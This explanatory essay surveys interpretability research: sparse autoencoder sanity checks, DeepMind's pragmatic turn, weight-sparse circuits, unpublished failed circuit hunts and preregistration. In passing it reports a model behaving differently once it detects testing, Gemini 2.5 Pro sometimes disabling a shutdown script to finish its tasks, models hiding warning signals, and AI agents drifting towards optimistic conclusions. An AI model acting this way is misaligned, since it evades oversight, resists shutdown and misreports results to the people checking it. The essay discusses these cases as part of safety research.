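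In February 2026, after DeepMind's decisions, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided the missing list of true features by inventing data for which they had one. They generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each data point from about 20 of them. They trained four kinds of SAE on this data, each with exactly 3,200 features, and measured how closely any learned direction $d_j$ matched each true direction $f_i$:

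$$\mathrm{Recovery}(f_i) = \max_j \frac{f_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert f_i \rVert\,\lVert d_j \rVert}$$

When all the true features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. The other three kinds of SAE recovered almost none but still explained about 67% of the variance in the data, so an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well using the wrong features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, mainly the most common features.

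The team then trained SAEs on a real model, Gemma 2 2B, and compared them with versions that had a part held at or near random values. In one version the decoder's directions stayed random, and in another they could move only a limited distance from their random starting points. In the third, the encoder weights, which largely determine when each feature activates, stayed random. These versions scored nearly as well as ordinary SAEs on four standard measures:

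| Measure | Trained SAEs | Versions with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, scored automatically | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The comparison versions were only partly random. With a fixed decoder, an SAE can still learn when each feature should activate. The limited-movement version required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, which allows a learned perpendicular component up to 0.6 times as long as the whole vector. The result therefore shows only that these four scores can't establish that trained features are meaningful, not that the features are meaningless. This is still a problem for anyone who trusts a circuit because its features look interpretable.

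### What the team gave up

Google DeepMind's team announced a change of strategy in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Until then it had worked mainly towards a general, deep understanding of networks, hoping that this would eventually make advanced AI safer. It would now choose specific safety problems and use whatever methods solved them. The team replied "In a strictly technical sense yes" to the objection that it was just giving up. It described full reverse-engineering as one bet among several and didn't ask others to stop pursuing it.

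The team adopted three rules to keep researchers from fooling themselves. The most important was to test progress on a proxy task, which is a measurable stand-in for the real goal. Their main example came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0% because the model detected that it was being tested. When Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with this detection from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The method that worked best used a direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it.

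Researchers could still explore freely, but only for a fixed period. The team aimed to know within two weeks whether a direction was working. Anyone who wanted to continue without a proxy task could set another limited period, but should do so only once.

The team was also expected to try the simplest method first. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and added a sentence giving priority to shutdown. Gemini then always complied, so the team did not examine the model's internals.

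These rules would exclude most circuit searches like those researchers ran on GPT-2 small. The team left tiny language models and toy models off its list of settings likely to be useful, and said it would hold projects on them to a higher standard. The factual recall project made clear progress before it stalled, so a time limit alone might not have stopped it, but requiring a practical task probably would have. Short limits also make negative results less informative, because failing to find a circuit in two weeks is weak evidence that none exists.

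The DeepMind team described a counterexample to its own time limit. Researchers supervised by Anthropic's Jack Lindsey spent a month or two studying a model's "assistant" persona without a clear goal, and found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. Lindsey used practical tasks mainly as a final check. The DeepMind team thought this approach made sense for Lindsey's group because the group had early access to new models and good judgement about what to pursue, but doubted that most readers were in the same position.

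### Failed experiments and judgements about time

Some of the team's reasons came from poor experimental results. SAE probes generalised worse than linear probes, SAEs did poorly at removing knowledge from models, and a simple direction matched or beat SAEs on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Large approximation errors persisted, and the team saw no sign that they would go away. Self-repair by backup components had also made it hard to get clean results from interventions. This problem affects circuits directly, but most of the other evidence was about SAEs. The team wrote that it was disappointed by progress on full reverse-engineering, including its own, but didn't name any failed attempt to find a circuit.

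Other reasons were judgements about time and usefulness. The team wanted its work to pay off within about ten years and gave particular weight to the possibility of artificial general intelligence within two to five years. It thought that current models, which can deceive or notice when they are being tested, offered better research problems than earlier models. It also believed that an additional researcher would do more good on practical tasks. Finally, it forecast that inherently interpretable models were unlikely to become cheap enough for the most capable systems.

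The team said its strongest argument was that the new approach seemed to have more impact, which is also a judgement. Someone could accept the results of every failed experiment and still pursue full understanding if they expected to have more time or thought partial understanding would not be enough. The team anticipated part of this reply and argued that frequent feedback would speed up research even if advanced AI were 20 years away.

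In a footnote, the team suggested that networks contain some structure that people can read, plus a long tail of messy heuristics, and that interpretability had succeeded only on the readable part. This would explain why many searches for circuits find a few sensible components and then stall. The team offered no experiment to test this view and said its decision didn't depend on it.

### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

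The strongest evidence for continuing had appeared a month earlier in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). This OpenAI paper introduced the method that Drori later replicated. The researchers trained small models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron could connect to only a few others and had less opportunity to mix concepts.

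The team wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible completions, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the model's loss at a chosen level when the activations of all other nodes were replaced with their averages. At the same accuracy, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar overall ability. Deleting a circuit's nodes from the full model severely reduced its performance on the task.

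The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Near the input, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the output, so the model predicts the matching mark.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and a second head treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. From this, the team predicted that long lists would make the model fail, because more text dilutes the average. The full model did fail on them, as did ordinary models of similar ability. DeepMind's team accepts such handcrafted examples as proxy tasks for testing understanding, so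 the bracket circuit passes one of its tests, though the behaviour has little practical importance.

These results come from three tasks that Gao and colleagues chose because they looked simple. Explaining each circuit by hand took about one researcher-day. The models are also very inefficient to train and run, and the team doesn't expect them ever to match the most capable systems. It couldn't go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. It also tried to use a sparse model to help explain an existing ordinary one by linking the two, but got only preliminary results. Drori's replication cast doubt on how faithfully such circuits describe the model.

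### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, the paper's first author, responded to DeepMind's team within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, noting that he wasn't speaking for OpenAI. He compared methods that observe a model from outside to debugging with print statements, which reveal a little at a time and can mislead. Full understanding, he argued, would be like using a debugger, and would help most when two explanations, such as honest and scheming behaviour, predict the same outputs. He also argued that people who know why a safety method works can better judge whether it will keep working on future models.

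Gao argued that ambitious work does provide feedback, because researchers can test whether a feature's description predicts its activations well enough to replace them, and whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. By these standards he saw clear progress since 2022. The IOI circuit contained more than two dozen whole attention heads, while his team explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (the separate signals within a head). He admitted that the comparison is imperfect, because his team trained new models instead of explaining an existing one.

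Gao conceded that every existing method scored zero on the strictest tests he could devise, so researchers had to use weaker tests. He took this to mean that the field has plenty of progress left to measure, but it also shows how far the programme is from its goal. Gao counts better explanations of small models as progress, while DeepMind's team thinks that ambitious work, like any other, should show its value on practical tasks.

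One commenter on Gao's essay doubted that the goal made sense, arguing that a large model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. The commenter still wanted ambitious work to continue alongside other approaches. A supporter replied that a model trained against a warning signal may learn to hide it, and that a thorough understanding could be harder to evade than a simple detector.

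This supporter also thought that critics were judging the programme too early, and that an approach should count as promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with AI systems doing much of the work. A commenter on DeepMind's post similarly argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another thought that if time was too short for the real work, people should try to slow AI development instead of lowering their ambitions.

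DeepMind's team accepted that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs, and said its members disagreed about how much of it to do. But the team thought that researchers already did too much of it because they enjoyed it, and that many stuck with unproductive ideas for too long.

No failed experiment can refute the argument that a research programme needs more time, because a slow programme and a hopeless one can look the same for years. The argument is stronger if its supporters can name intermediate results that would change their minds. Gao suggested one possible milestone, a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, but set no date for it.

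### The dispute in 2026

Some researchers looked for a position between DeepMind's and Gao's. In December 2025, *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposed training AI assistants to interpret other models. An assistant would learn to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, passing the information through a short list of concepts that a person can inspect. The author thought that DeepMind's approach neglected how networks build complex computations from simpler ones, and that Gao's might be impossible. But under this proposal, people would get answers from the assistant without necessarily learning the circuit themselves. In January 2026, an Oxford group's *Automated interp Research Agenda* cited the limits of SAE features as a reason either to rethink the basic units of analysis or to question models in ordinary language.

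Experiments published in 2026 supported both sides. Korznikov's results strengthened the case against relying on SAE features, but they don't apply to weight-sparse models, whose circuits consist of the model's own neurons and weights. Gao had admitted that randomly chosen neurons and connections were much harder to interpret than those in his team's selected circuits. In July, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) addressed this weakness by looking for explanations of single weights in Gao's coding model, in Drori's pair of sparse and ordinary story models, and in the ordinary model Pythia-70M. It found them for a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models, far more than in the ordinary ones.

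The study's broader claim is that a large fraction of all the weights in such models can be explained, but that fraction includes weights that are zero, which need no explanation. Because all the models were small, the result also doesn't address DeepMind's main objection, which is about the resources needed to apply these techniques to the most capable systems.

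## Why failed circuit hunts go unpublished

Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction publicly, so anyone can argue with its reasons. A circuit hunt can also fail without any announcement, when the researcher moves on to another project. The work then joins the file drawer, the body of finished or abandoned studies that nobody published. A messy result gets published only if the researcher finishes the project, writes it up and submits it, and reviewers then accept it.

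### From the laptop to the drawer

A researcher looking for the circuit behind some behaviour may get a graph of 800 edges that she can't explain. She will probably try other settings, and if one of them gives a readable graph, the project becomes a success. If none does, she has to decide when to stop, and nobody asks her to record anything when she does. Boris the Brave abandoned his third project at about this point.

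Stopping early is often sensible, but a hunt dropped after two weeks, the limit DeepMind's team now sets itself, leaves little to write about. By then the researcher will have tried only a few settings and probably won't have checked that her search could find a circuit in a model known to contain one.

Researchers may decide that even solid results don't amount to a paper. In their March 2025 post, Smith and colleagues described their SAE findings as snippets that they "didn't consider a good fit for turning into a paper". They didn't explain this judgement, but some of the snippets make it easy to understand. In one, the team compared ways of adapting SAEs to a chat model. They trained some SAEs from scratch on conversations and fine-tuned others that they had first trained on ordinary text. They also tried resetting some features at random before fine-tuning, and adding prompts from their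 harmful-intent task to the training data. Training on conversations helped, but the variants all did about equally well, so the team recommended a little fine-tuning, which took the least compute. This result is useful to anyone about to train such an SAE, but it seems hard to turn into a conference paper.

Researchers whose next job depends on their publications have less reason to post negative results on a forum than a laboratory team with a large readership does. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) write in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that researchers work to deadlines and try to publish as many novel papers as possible, and that checking or correcting existing work takes time and brings little prestige or career benefit, especially if it concerns only a small part of a paper. They are arguing for a reviewing platform they want to build, and they cite no survey, but their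 account fits what the organisers of several workshops say about the work they receive.

Lan and colleagues also say that such results end up instead in blog posts, Twitter threads, Discord servers and private correspondence, where people who follow the right researchers learn that a method failed but newcomers don't. For example, Google DeepMind left negative toy experiments out of its factual recall series, and they became known through a commenter who had heard about them privately.

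When Kantamneni and colleagues began testing whether SAEs were useful, they found "surprisingly few" earlier studies in which SAEs had failed to help with a practical task, and knew of only two. Chaudhary and Geiger had found SAE features worse than ordinary neurons at separating different kinds of geographic knowledge, and Farrell and colleagues had found them less effective than simpler methods at removing knowledge about bioweapons. The team included two members of DeepMind's SAE project who knew the field well, which makes the remark somewhat more credible. But the team could name only three studies in which SAEs did help, so there may be few published failures simply because researchers had run few such tests.

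Their own study shows how much work a convincing negative result can take. They collected 113 classification datasets and compared SAE probes with five other kinds of classifier, trying ten settings for each. For each dataset, they chose the best method on one part of the data and scored it on another, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. Under ordinary conditions, SAE probes were chosen on 14 datasets, and including them slightly lowered the average score. The team then repeated the main results on a second language model. They needed all this because a claim that a method doesn't help is open to the objection that somebody else would have used it better. One success is enough to show that a method can work, so Wang and colleagues could present the IOI circuit based on one task in one model.

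### What a reviewer can't check

A paper that reports a failed search for a circuit is hard to review because the failure doesn't establish whether the network contains the circuit, which is what readers want to know. The reviewer can ask for another method, a different set of contrasting prompts or a larger dictionary of features, and there is no natural point at which to stop asking.

Benchmarks settle many arguments of this kind in machine learning. Kantamneni's team could show that SAE probes lost to a standard classifier on the same test data, and even a reviewer who disliked the conclusion had to accept the scores. Circuit research has no agreed score for whether a person understands a behaviour. Faithfulness comes closest, but its value depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. Researchers have built models with known circuits, such as those made with Tracr, and Lan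 and colleagues mention leaderboards that rank interpretability methods. These can show that a search method works in general, but not whether GPT-2 has a simple circuit for the behaviour in the paper, because nobody knows the correct circuits of a normally trained model in advance. Models built to follow a known algorithm may not resemble normally trained ones closely enough for the results to carry over.

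The organisers of the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP write that a "near-universal focus on improvements in benchmarks" makes failures especially hard to publish in language processing. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues make the same complaint about machine learning as a whole in *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*. Reviewers often rate a new method mainly by its predictive performance, so one that doesn't beat the best score looks worthless. Circuit research often has the opposite problem. Without a score, reviewers must judge whether the explanation is convincing, and a failed hunt doesn't produce one.

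Reviewers also struggle with positive results. Lan and colleagues open with the dispute over how small networks learn group operations, such as clock arithmetic. Chughtai's team and Stander's team published conflicting explanations, and both passed peer review. Wu and colleagues later concluded that each was partly right, and that the two accounts couldn't be compared because they used different methods. If peer review can accept two incompatible explanations of one network, it can't be expected to settle whether a failed search was thorough.

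Reviewers could judge results better if they reran the experiments, but they rarely have time. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had three team members check 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people, against a fixed list of questions. They ran the code and tested whether the findings held elsewhere, which took an average of 2.2 hours per piece. The team also built an automated checker to do the same job, and over 90% of the pieces failed at least one of its reproducibility tests. That figure probably overstates how often human work fails, because most of the pieces came from AI agents and the team counted a test as failed if any one of three automated runs failed it.

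The researchers also gave another version of the checker only the written report. It agreed with the human experts 84.7% of the time on whether the claims fitted the stated goals and evidence, nearly as often as the full version (89.3%). On reproducibility, it agreed with them only 26.4% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the full version. The checker was an AI system, and a human reviewer might do better. Still, a paper about a failed hunt is only as useful as the search behind it, and the quality of a search is much harder to judge from the text than whether the claims fit the evidence.

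### The filter in numbers

Even moderate pressure against messy results can badly distort the published record. The following numbers are invented to show how. Suppose researchers start 100 circuit hunts and 25 end cleanly, with a small circuit that somebody can explain. They publish 80% of the clean hunts and 10% of the messy ones. The published record then contains 20 clean hunts and 7.5 messy ones, so the share that look clean is

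$$\frac{25 \times 0.8}{25 \times 0.8 + 75 \times 0.1} = \frac{20}{27.5} \approx 73\%$$

Even if every one of these papers is accurate, a newcomer reading them would expect nearly three in four circuit hunts to succeed, when the real figure is one in four.

The distortion depends only on the ratio between the two publication rates. The odds that a hunt ends cleanly are 1 to 3, and clean hunts are eight times as likely to be published, so the odds among published hunts are 8 to 3, or about 73% clean. Publishing 40% of clean hunts and 5% of messy ones would give the same result. The ratio can reach eight without anyone being especially biased. If a messy hunt is half as likely as a clean one to be finished, half as likely to be written up once finished, and half as likely to be accepted after that, it is one-eighth as likely to be published.

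The same arithmetic shows why nobody can work out the size of the file drawer from published papers. Suppose a careful reader finds that 73% of published hunts are clean. The share of all hunts that ended cleanly could be almost anything, depending on the strength of the filter:

| How many times likelier clean hunts are to reach print | Share of all hunts that ended cleanly |
|---|---|
| 1 (no filter) | 73% |
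| 2 | 57% |
| 4 | 40% |
| 8 | 25% |
| 20 | 12% |

Choosing between these rows would require knowing how many hunts researchers began, and the first-hand statements don't include that number. Kantamneni's team counted published failures, Lan's team described where unpublished ones collect, and DeepMind's remark concerned a single project. Anthropic's estimate that its graphs gave insight on about a quarter of prompts is closer to a success rate, but it is a share of prompts, not projects. These statements show that some failed hunts go unpublished, but not how many. A direct count would have to start from a list of projects made at the outset, such as those a mentoring programme accepts in a given year, and follow each one until it ended.

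The example also assumes that researchers label every hunt correctly, which is optimistic. Suppose that in 15 of the 75 messy hunts, they keep changing settings until a tidy graph appears, then publish these results at the same rate as genuine successes. The published record now has 32 hunts that look clean and 6 that don't, so 84% look clean, but 12 of the 32 have no simple circuit behind them. Publishing more failures would not correct those 12, because the researchers believe they succeeded.

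### Where a failed hunt could go

Several venues invite papers on failed research, and some exist mainly for that purpose. They differ in what they expect these papers to contain and in how much credit they give. An archival venue publishes the paper in its proceedings as a finished work. A non-archival venue lets researchers present the work and still publish it elsewhere, but the presentation generally counts for less on a CV.

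The workshops closest to circuit research have welcomed negative results from the start. The organisers of the first one, held at the machine learning conference ICML, explicitly invited them in *Mechanistic interpretability workshop happening at ICML 2024*. For its 2025 edition, at the larger conference NeurIPS, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) asked for papers that "convincingly argue for why they further the field". The organisers later added in *Reminder* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025) that they would accept inconclusive work if its strengths and weaknesses were clear, and would reject papers that omitted or played down significant limitations. Udell's report could plausibly have met the second condition, but the first would have been harder to meet. The 2026 workshop accepted work at any stage but published no proceedings (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop,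 *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026).

Two other workshops specialise in negative results, and both ask authors to explain why something failed. The "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" initiative (ICBINB) devoted its 2026 workshop to the shortcomings of large language models. Its organisers asked for a clearly stated problem, a solution proposed in earlier work, the negative outcome with figures, and an investigation of the cause, "ideally an answer", with lessons that others can act on. They relaxed these requirements only for papers of up to two pages. The workshop had two awards, one for the most surprising negative result and one for the best explained. The Insights workshop is less demanding. If a technique that many people would think reasonable doesn't work, its organisers want "some explanation/hypothesis", so an honest guess might be enough.

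It is reasonable to require a negative result to explain why the hunt failed, since a bare report of failure teaches little. But this requirement excludes the most common kind of stalled hunt, in which the researcher can't tell whether the method, her hypotheses or the network was at fault. A student with an 800-edge graph and no idea why it is so large could not meet it. Google DeepMind's factual recall team could have, because it had an argument for why memorisation leaves no readable steps.

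Other venues want the failure to concern somebody else's published claim. BlackboxNLP (2026), a long-running workshop on interpreting language models, has added a special track for reproducing established interpretability results, with random baselines, measured effect sizes, and tests on new datasets and models. Its organisers admit that such work is "typically challenging to publish". The NeurIPS *Call for Reproducibility Papers* invites failures to reproduce a result as well as confirmations, but only for claims published since 2025 in leading machine learning conferences and journals. A new test of the IOI circuit alone would not qualify, because the original claim is several years too old. Neither track suits a failed search for the circuit behind a behaviour that nobody had studied, because there is no earlier claim to test.

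NeurIPS has also opened its main programme to failures, at least formally. For the 2026 conference, it asked authors to choose a contribution type, and one option is "Negative Results", which has a high bar for significance and originality (NeurIPS, 2026). The organisers gave two examples. Kleinberg and colleagues proved in a 2017 paper that a risk score can't satisfy several definitions of fairness at once, and Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that the usual explanations of why models perform well on new data don't work for neural networks. Both papers established that something widely believed was false, which an unsuccessful search can't do. Chen and colleagues' argument that superposition produces many redundant circuits would suit this category much better than a circuit hunt that researchers abandoned because they ran out of ideas. Choosing the category is also risky, because nobody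 can change the type after submission.

The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) comes closest to offering a place for an ordinary failed hunt. Under its *Acceptance Criteria*, reviewers judge whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. They may not reject a paper for lacking novelty or impact, and if they are unsure about interest, they should assume it exists. If the evidence falls short of a claim, the researchers may run more experiments or claim less. A team could therefore withdraw the claim that a network has no circuit for some behaviour and keep the claim that three named methods, all of which found a planted circuit in a test model, didn't find one. However, the editors say reviewers could reject a class report that reruns a paper's experiments without any general lesson, and a hunt with one method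 on one prompt might well fail for the same reason.

Researchers can also skip peer review. Forum posts have no entry requirements, and Anthropic's interpretability team puts short notes on preliminary work on its own website. Researchers get credit for a forum post only if people notice it, and few noticed Udell's negative result.

These are the deadlines and rewards for the venues most open to negative results or replications:

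| Outlet | 2026 deadline | What the researcher gets |
|---|---|---|
| ICBINB | 31 January | A presentation; the organisers hadn't settled whether there would be proceedings |
| Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, ICML | 8 May | A presentation |
| Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP | 1 June | A paper of up to four pages in the proceedings |
| BlackboxNLP, special track | 30 July | A presentation; the call doesn't specify whether papers enter the proceedings |
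| NeurIPS, reproducibility track | TMLR acceptance by 30 September | A presentation of a paper that TMLR has already published |
| TMLR | None | A journal paper |
| LessWrong and similar forums | None | Votes and comments |

A researcher who gave up on a circuit in early October 2026 had missed every dated deadline in this list. The uncertainty about ICBINB may not matter much, since the 2025 edition's papers appeared in an archival volume, Proceedings of Machine Learning Research's *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* (2025). TMLR papers can also be selected for a major conference, and NeurIPS chose 64 for its 2026 journal track. A paper on a failed hunt would compete for those places with everything else the journal publishes.

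### Reasons not to publish every failure

Writing up a failure properly takes time that a researcher could spend on the next hunt. She has to rerun experiments she abandoned halfway, add the controls she skipped and clean up code she never meant to share. If she can report only that one method failed on one behaviour for unclear reasons, few people will benefit.

Publishing all 100 hunts in the invented example, instead of 27 or 28, would also give reviewers between three and four times as many papers to read. Bai and colleagues report that submissions to NeurIPS rose from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025, and AI agents can now produce research reports in bulk. Some agents in their study worked on open questions, such as finding the circuits involved in sarcasm. Bai and colleagues argue that such agents should be able to report that they found nothing instead of drifting towards an optimistic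 conclusion. That is the right standard of honesty, but thousands of automated hunts could then produce more null results than anybody can read, most of them from searches that no person had examined.

Weak negative results can also mislead. Smith and colleagues cautioned that no single negative result should change anyone's mind much about SAEs, since nobody yet knew which tasks suit them best. They also found it "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues". Circuit searches have the same problem. If Conmy and colleagues had stopped after ACDC's first poor results on the Tracr models, they would have reported a failure that came only from the patching setting. The mistake would have been harder to catch on a real model, and other researchers might have avoided studying the behaviour for years.

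The risk that a published failure will put others off is a good reason to state what the search could have detected, but a weaker reason not to publish. People hear about unpublished failures anyway. A rumour on a Discord server that "someone tried that and it didn't work" can discourage them as much as a paper can, without the settings or code they would need to check it.

Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and Drori have all published failures, so the incentives against doing so are not overwhelming. Failures also became easier to find once researchers began testing SAEs against ordinary methods. Kantamneni's team had known of two negative studies, and by March 2025 Smith and colleagues could add that team's own results and a study of steering. Farrell's failure also gave later researchers something to measure against, because the test of knowledge removal became part of SAEBench, a standard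 set of tests for SAEs. All of these studies compared a general method with a rival. A team that gives up on the circuit behind one behaviour usually has no rival method to compare with, and it leaves nothing comparable for others to reuse unless it releases its prompts, settings and the graphs it couldn't explain.

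## Practices proposed to make failures visible

Even if researchers published more of their failed searches for circuits, nobody would know how many searches they had started, and some of the tidy graphs in published successes would still be due to luck. Researchers have proposed several practices that address one or both problems. Most come from other sciences, and hardly anyone has tried them on circuits.

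### What a circuit study could fix in advance

A researcher who preregisters a study makes a dated record of her hypotheses, planned analyses and decision rules before she sees the results. Readers can then tell which findings she predicted and which she explained afterwards. Medical researchers adopted the practice first, and ClinicalTrials.gov, a US register of trials that opened in 2000, now has over half a million entries. Psychologists took it up more widely after a project published in 2015 repeated 100 of their studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a significant result, but only 36% of the repeats did.

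*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, June 2026) proposes extending preregistration to experiments that treat language models as participants, for example by having them play economic games. Such experiments involve many defensible choices, and trying another takes seconds and costs pennies. To show how much these choices can matter, Vaccaro tested whether models are biased towards a number they have just seen, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis. Depending on the combination, the models showed a strong bias, no bias, or the opposite bias. Vaccaro doesn't discuss circuits, but searches for circuits also involve many choices, and repeating them on small models is inexpensive.

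A plan for a circuit study might look like this, with invented figures:

| Choice | Example commitment | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 500 sentences generated by a published script | Dropping sentences on which the circuit fails |
| Measurement | Score gap between the right and wrong names, with other components set to their averages | Switching to a metric or ablation that gives a tidier graph |
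| Threshold | At least 80% of the full model's score, with at most 100 edges | Loosening the limits until some graph passes |
| Explanation | A colleague who reads a one-page description can predict the model's errors on new prompts | Rewriting the labels until they fit |
| Stopping | 20 searches, then a report on all 20 | Stopping at the first neat graph |

The commitment about explanation is the hardest to write because there is no agreed test of understanding. But some teams have made predictions that they could have registered. Wang's team predicted that a second mention of Mary would cause errors in GPT-2 small, and Gao's team predicted that long lists would make its model choose the wrong bracket. A plan could require one such prediction and a minimum effect size. An explanation could then fail publicly even if its circuit had a high faithfulness score.

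### The objection that circuit work is exploratory

Circuit researchers seldom begin with a hypothesis they could preregister. Wang's team found the backup heads by accident, and Google DeepMind's factual recall team based many of its experiments on the results of earlier ones. A plan written at the start of either project would soon have been out of date.

Vaccaro replies that preregistration allows exploration as long as researchers label it. They can still report a surprising result, then test it in a second, preregistered study. The proposed template also allows staged plans, which state in advance how early results will change later steps. For example, researchers might plan to add 500 tokens of context if a model scores below 20% in a pilot. A circuit team could commit to trying 200 edges if no graph of 100 edges reaches its threshold, and to stopping if that fails too.

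Labelling work as exploratory works well for published successes but does less to expose failures. Many searches for circuits stall before the researcher has an explanation to test, and the label doesn't help readers if she never publishes the work. To make these searches visible, researchers would have to register the exploration itself, perhaps in two lines that name the model, the behaviour and the starting date. Entries with no result would then give a rough count of stalled searches, which nobody has now. The entries would take almost no effort to write, but rivals could see what a team was working on, and researchers would have little reason to return and mark a project as abandoned.

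### Registering after the fact

Preregistration does not stop a researcher from searching first and registering the winning settings afterwards. This is easier with a language model than with human participants, who must be recruited and paid. A researcher can run a whole experiment on GPT-2 small and register it the same day, and the registration will not show that the experiment came first.

As partial remedies, Vaccaro proposes that researchers sign a statement that they have not begun collecting data and disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts and which models they tried. Trying fifteen versions of a prompt is legitimate, but a researcher may have registered the one that gave the expected result, so readers should know about the other fourteen. Researchers could lie in both statements, though Vaccaro argues that a written record makes lying riskier. Circuit researchers could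 offer better proof that they had not begun collecting data by registering predictions about an unreleased model.

Some economists doubt that cheap experiments need these practices. Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who wrote that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that low cost is the problem, because expense used to limit how many versions a researcher could try. Publishing the code, which others consider enough, lets readers repeat only the final analysis and doesn't show them earlier versions.

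The argument that experiments are easy to run has some force for GPT-2 small, on which Mahale could rerun the IOI search thousands of times. It has much less force for Claude 3.5 Haiku, because outsiders can't run Anthropic's method on it.

### Evidence from psychology

Vaccaro cites early evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results, which suggests that registered plans limit the search for statistically significant results. But the outcome depends on the kind of preregistration. In the ordinary kind, the researcher files a plan, does the study and submits the finished paper. In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan before the researcher collects any data, and the journal decides whether to accept the paper before anyone knows the results.

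To isolate the effect of ordinary preregistration, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, left out registered reports. They matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 others on related topics from the same years, and counted how often the results were positive, meaning that they supported a hypothesis. They compared their figures with those of three earlier teams, led by Scheel, Toth and Schäfer:

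| Team | Kind of preregistration | Positive results, preregistered | Positive results, not preregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel | Registered reports only | 44% | 96% |
| Toth | Both kinds | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer | Both kinds | 64% | 79% |
| van den Akker | Ordinary only | 69% | 68% |

The pattern suggests that accepting papers before the results are known brings out more negative findings than preregistration alone. Preregistration doesn't stop journals from preferring positive results, or researchers from abandoning a paper when the results disappoint. The figures aren't strictly comparable, though. Scheel's team judged one hypothesis per paper and counted partial support as positive, while van den Akker's tried to include every hypothesis. Researchers also choose whether to preregister, and they may save registered reports for ideas they doubt.

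Ordinary preregistration was associated with better planning. In van den Akker's sample, 55% of the preregistered studies included a calculation of how many participants they needed, compared with 23% of the others. Toth's team found that 43% of preregistered studies had a predetermined rule for when to stop collecting data, compared with 2% of the rest. Few searches for circuits seem to have such a rule.

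*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers in psychology and neuroscience. The researchers rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and about the same for novelty and creativity.

Registered reports might also help with a problem peculiar to failed searches for circuits, where reviewers can always ask for one more method. Reviewers of a registered report read the plan and must name the checks they want, such as a trial on a model with a planted circuit, before anyone knows the outcome. The team can then publish a negative result if the experiment passes those checks. The drawback is delay, since researchers could often finish the whole experiment while waiting for the reviews.

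No AI research venue required preregistration in 2025, according to Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*. NeurIPS hosted workshops on it in 2020 and 2021, but they attracted few submissions compared with the main conference. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams also cite a survey in which researchers said preregistration could make projects longer and more stressful but recommended it overall. Mahale's preregistration is a rare example in circuit research, so nobody knows yet whether the practice would change what the field publishes.

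### Reporting every prompt tried

A prompt log lists every prompt a team ran its method on and the result, including the prompts that produced nothing useful. For Anthropic's estimate of a quarter, a log would supply the missing number of prompts the team tried.

Vaccaro's template covers much of what a log should include. Researchers record the exact wording of each prompt, how many earlier versions they tried, the model version and the settings. For commercial models, Vaccaro encourages them to keep all inputs and outputs, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. A log for a circuit search should also record why the team chose each prompt, whether it had already seen the graph, and whether the result counted as a success under a rule fixed beforehand.

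The value of a log is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a team draws ten prompts at random from a dataset, runs its method on all of them, and can explain every one. If the method's true failure rate is $p$, the chance of ten successes is $(1-p)^{10}$. The highest failure rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^{10} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

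The team can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that its method fails on at most about 26% of such prompts. That is a weak guarantee, but testing more prompts would lower the limit quickly, to 6% with 50 successes out of 50 and 1% with 300 out of 300.

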